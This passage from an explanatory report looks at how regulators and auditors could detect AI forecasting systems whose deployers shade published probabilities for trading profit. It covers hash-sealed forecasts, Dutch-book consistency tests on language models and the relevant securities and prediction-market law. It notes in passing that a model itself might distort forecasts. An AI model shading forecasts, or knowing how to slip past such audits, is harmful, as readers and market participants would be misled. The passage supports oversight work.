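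A regulator could distinguish honest errors from shading by letting the deployer trade on only a random half of its forecasts. Honest errors would be equally large in both halves, while shading for trading profit would appear only in the half the deployer could trade on. Detecting a 5-point shading this way would take about 3,100 forecasts.

An auditor who can see the system's original output can detect a changed forecast without knowing the outcome. If the log shows 70% and the deployer published 55%, someone changed the number. The auditor still has to know that the log is complete and that nobody wrote it afterwards.

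### Sealing forecasts in advance

A deployer can prove that it made a forecast by a certain date without revealing the forecast until later:

1. The deployer saves the question, the forecast and a long random number in a file.
2. Software applies a *hash function* to the file, which produces a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one.
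3. The deployer publishes the fingerprint somewhere that records the date and that it can't edit.
4. On an agreed date, the deployer publishes the file. Anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches.

The random number keeps the forecast secret in the meantime. Without it, a reader could write a version of the file for each whole-number forecast from 0% to 100%, compute the 101 fingerprints and see which one matched.

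The deployer must also publish the list of questions in advance, with exactly one forecast for each. Otherwise, a deployer that knows nothing about ten yes-or-no questions can seal a 90% forecast and a 10% forecast for each, then open only the ten that turned out well. Its average squared error would be 0.01, whereas an honest forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.25. To prevent this, readers can assign the worst possible score to any forecast that the deployer fails to open.

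It is better if someone other than the deployer chooses the questions, because the deployer could pick only those in which it has no stake. One fingerprint can cover a whole batch, so 100,000 forecasts would need only one published string.

A public list also makes silence more informative, because a deployer that has sealed a forecast can't pretend that it never made one.

A sealed forecast can still be dishonest, because the deployer could alter the number or pick its favorite from several runs before sealing it. This is harder if software automatically seals every run before any employee sees it. An auditor could then compare the sealed output with what the deployer published, but would need other tests to find out whether the model itself had distorted the forecast. Sealing also doesn't help readers who need the forecast immediately, and the deployer can trade on it while it is sealed.

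### Contradictions between forecasts

An auditor doesn't need to wait for outcomes to check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Dutch Books for Language Models* by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning. A *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, exists only if no single set of beliefs could have produced all the probabilities.

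Researchers asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares, for 100 combinations of share and date. The 14 questions for each combination were logically related, but the models answered each one in a separate session. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, a 38.3% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.7% chance that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to only 78.3%. If $1 contracts were priced at these probabilities, a bettor could buy one on each of the two ranges, sell one on the combined range and make 3.3 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1 cents per contract.

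The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per contract for gpt-oss-120b and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b all 14 questions at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore ask related questions separately, as different customers would. Repeating each question and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

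Irrelevant remarks from the user also made the model less consistent. The largest effects came from remarks that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". A remark that the user had about 10% of their savings in the company had a smaller but statistically significant effect. This measure doesn't show whether the forecasts became more favorable to that user, which a test for shading would need to measure.

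Forecasts can be distorted and still be consistent with one another. Suppose a system gives three rival drugs chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the first to win approval, but a deployer with a stake in the first drug publishes 70%, 18% and 12%. These figures add up to 100%, and if the deployer calculates all its related forecasts from them, no bettor can find a contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but consistent.

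A consistency check is more likely to catch a deployer that edits one number and forgets to adjust the others. If the deployer raises the chance of approval by 5 points but leaves the chance of rejection unchanged, a bettor can make 2.5 cents per contract. That is about 12 times gpt-oss-120b's average, so an auditor might well notice it. With Mistral Small 3.2, an auditor could not distinguish the edit from the model's ordinary contradictions.

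The check also works on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead and found average guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per contract. A contradiction shows that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one or whether the error was deliberate.

### Comparing independent systems

An auditor could also put the same questions to several companies' systems. Two forecasts of the same event usually differ from each other by much less than either differs from the outcome. Suppose the differences between two systems' honest forecasts average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If one system then shaded its forecasts by 5 points, the auditor could detect it with only about 30 independent questions, without waiting for the events.

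A system's forecasts can differ from those of other systems because they are more accurate. Deployers also tend to trade where their system disagrees with the others, so even an honest system's forecasts will differ in the direction of its deployer's positions. Comparing systems is more useful for detecting bias from interests that don't depend on the forecast, such as the deployer's ties to a long-standing client. Agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because systems built on similar models make similar mistakes.

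Comparing systems can therefore identify suspicious forecasts sooner, while outcomes and logs help to show whether the suspicion was justified.

### Rules for deployers

All these checks are easier if the deployer has to disclose its trading positions, and less necessary if it has none. The strictest rule would bar a company that publishes forecasts from trading on them. A weaker rule would separate the employees who forecast from those who trade, as the 2003 settlement did with analysts and bankers. Exchanges face a similar question about their own trading businesses, and Yang's *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* reports that regulators are examining those businesses. A full ban would leave less money for forecasting research, which trading profits help pay for, and it wouldn't remove clients' influence.

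A holding period would stop a deployer from selling soon after it publishes. In the 40-cent example, a deployer that has bought 1,000 contracts and must keep them until the event expects to make $300 whatever it then publishes, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But it could still publish a false 30% forecast to lower the price before buying. To prevent that, the rule would also have to bar it from buying for some time after publication.

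Disclosing positions is less of a burden on the deployer, but the disclosure has to include which contracts the deployer holds, how many, when it bought them and whether it plans to sell. Even then, many readers will adjust too little for the conflict of interest, as the guessers did in the coin-jar experiment.

Under simultaneous release, a deployer would give every reader the forecast at the same moment, as governments do with major economic statistics. This would stop it from giving favored clients a different number or an early look. The deployer could still charge clients to choose the questions, but a client that wanted to trade on the answer would pay less because it would no longer get the answer first.

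Public funding could pay for forecasts that have little value unless they are secret. FutureSearch charges $8 per forecast, so 100,000 forecasts would cost $800,000, while sponsoring a market for each would cost up to $6.9 million. But the funder may have its own interests. A government, for example, might prefer forecasts that give its policies high odds of success, so it should not be able to choose which results to release after seeing them.

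### Trading ahead of published advice

Long before AI, American law was dealing with forecasters who buy a stock, publish a prediction about it and then sell. The leading case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1963. The company sold an investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments. Each time, the price rose within a few days and the company sold at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades.

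This practice is called *scalping*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for a court order requiring the company to disclose it. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the company intended to harm its clients or that the clients had lost money.

The Supreme Court reversed those decisions. It held that under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 the SEC didn't have to prove either point, and that the company couldn't defend itself by saying it believed its own advice. An adviser who secretly trades this way may, perhaps without realizing it, recommend a share because the recommendation will raise its price. Clients need to know about the trades to judge the advice.

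For forecasts covered by this law, the ruling avoids the hardest problem in the statistical tests, which is collecting enough resolved forecasts to establish shading. A regulator doesn't need 780 of them, because showing that the adviser hid the trades is enough. However, the court required only disclosure and did not forbid advisers from trading on the effects of their advice.

### When a forecaster counts as a publisher

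The Advisers Act does not cover everyone who writes about investments. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the newsletters of Christopher Lowe, an adviser with criminal convictions whose registration the SEC had revoked. The court held that the newsletters fell within the act's exclusion for genuine publications "of general and regular circulation", so the SEC could not stop Lowe from publishing them without registration. It explained that Congress mainly wanted to regulate personalized advice and did not want to license the press.

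According to guidance from Interactive Brokers, the exclusion applies only if the publication is genuine, gives disinterested or impersonal advice, and has a general and regular circulation.

A company that sends all its subscribers the same stock forecasts every month looks like a publisher, while one whose system examines a customer's savings and recommends selling a particular share, for a fee, looks more like an adviser. Many AI forecasts fall between the two. For example, a system might give the same answer to everyone who asks about a company's earnings. That answer is impersonal, but it has no regular circulation. Neither decision settles whether the system's deployer is an adviser. A deployer that secretly held shares in the company would also have trouble claiming to be disinterested.

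Publishers still have to obey the general laws against securities fraud. The Advisers Act covers advice about securities, so it doesn't apply to a flood or election forecast that a city or newspaper buys for its own use.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 deals with scalping more directly. A person commits market manipulation under it by taking a position in a financial instrument, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price, without properly disclosing the conflict at the same time. People who publish investment recommendations must also take reasonable care to present them objectively and disclose their interests. A bare probability that regulators will approve a drug may not count as a recommendation, and an election forecast usually would not. The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI but does not specifically require forecasters to disclose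 their trading positions.

### Insider trading on prediction markets

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that offer contracts on events. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, prohibits intentional or reckless deception in connection with trades in these contracts, including materially false or misleading statements (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026). The rule does not create a general duty to disclose information that would move the price. Trading on confidential information is usually unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

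The rule therefore treats withholding a forecast very differently from distorting one. If a deployer's system forecasts 70% from public data and the deployer buys at 40 cents without disclosing the forecast, it probably breaks no law. If it first publishes a forecast of 30% to lower the price, it may have committed fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the deployer did not believe the published forecast, and a sealed copy of the system's original output would help them do so.

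The CFTC probably could not use the same authority to make deployers publish their forecasts. The law behind the rule, quoted in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, bars such rules from forcing anyone to disclose nonpublic information that could move a price, unless a statement would be misleading without it.

Exchanges can go further than the law. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Polymarket's rules from March forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone who can shape the outcome. Kalshi said the same month that it would block politicians, athletes and other relevant people from certain markets. It had already given a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast a two-year suspension and a $20,397.58 penalty, which included the editor's $5,397.58 profit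 (JD Supra, *Prediction Market Surveillance*).

The ban on betting by people who can shape an outcome might apply to forecasters too. A deployer has some influence over the events it predicts if its forecasts could start a bank run or help a crowdfunding campaign. Levin and colleagues call this *structural risk* and distinguish it from *informational risk*, which comes from confidential facts.

Enforcement increased during 2026. At the end of March, the CFTC's enforcement director said in a speech at NYU Law that prediction markets were not exempt from scrutiny for insider trading. By August, prosecutors had charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Polymarket was also referring cases to prosecutors (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In September,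 a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

The rules were still changing in late 2026. In February, the SEC's chairman claimed authority over some prediction-market products, according to Latham & Watkins' *Why Prediction Market Regulation Is At Major Inflection Point*. In June, a House committee advanced a partial ban on prediction markets, as Roll Call reported in *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026). By the end of October, the SEC was monitoring the markets for insider trading and fraud, and contracts on corporate earnings had raised new questions about which agency was responsible (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*). Those contracts matter to companies like Mantic, whose systems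 forecast earnings in bulk.

On 23 November, the CFTC replaced nine years of temporary arrangements with permanent rules for reporting event contract data. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, adds that the agency ordered that traders be identified. Such records could help the CFTC match a deployer's positions with its published forecasts, though the public would still need the deployer to disclose its positions.

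### Confidential facts and public data

In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that seemed to draw on inside knowledge of OpenAI. Thirteen of the accounts opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's browser and were used to bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't identify the bettors.

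Someone who predicted the same launch date from job advertisements and public software updates could generally bet on it lawfully, even though whoever took the other side would lose just as much. The law distinguishes the two cases by where the information came from and what the trader owed to its source. It doesn't forbid a trader from knowing more than others.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has argued that insider trading gives people a financial incentive to reveal information, but *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that ordinary users may leave these markets if they think they are always betting against illegally informed insiders. Users could also leave if they were always betting against a much better forecasting system, even a lawful one.

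The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also says that research based on public data is not in itself inside information. But a respected institution's views may count as inside information before publication if the market routinely expects them and they help to set prices. An employee of a successful forecaster could therefore break the law by trading on its forecast the night before release, even if every fact behind the forecast was public.

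A forecasting system can also mix public and confidential information. If a drug company uploads unpublished trial results and asks for the chance of approval, the forecast will reflect those results, and a deployer that traded on it could be breaching a duty to the client. The question alone may be confidential, as when a company asks how regulators would respond to a merger it hasn't announced. A deployer that both serves clients and trades would have to keep clients' questions, files and answers away from its traders and the system they use.
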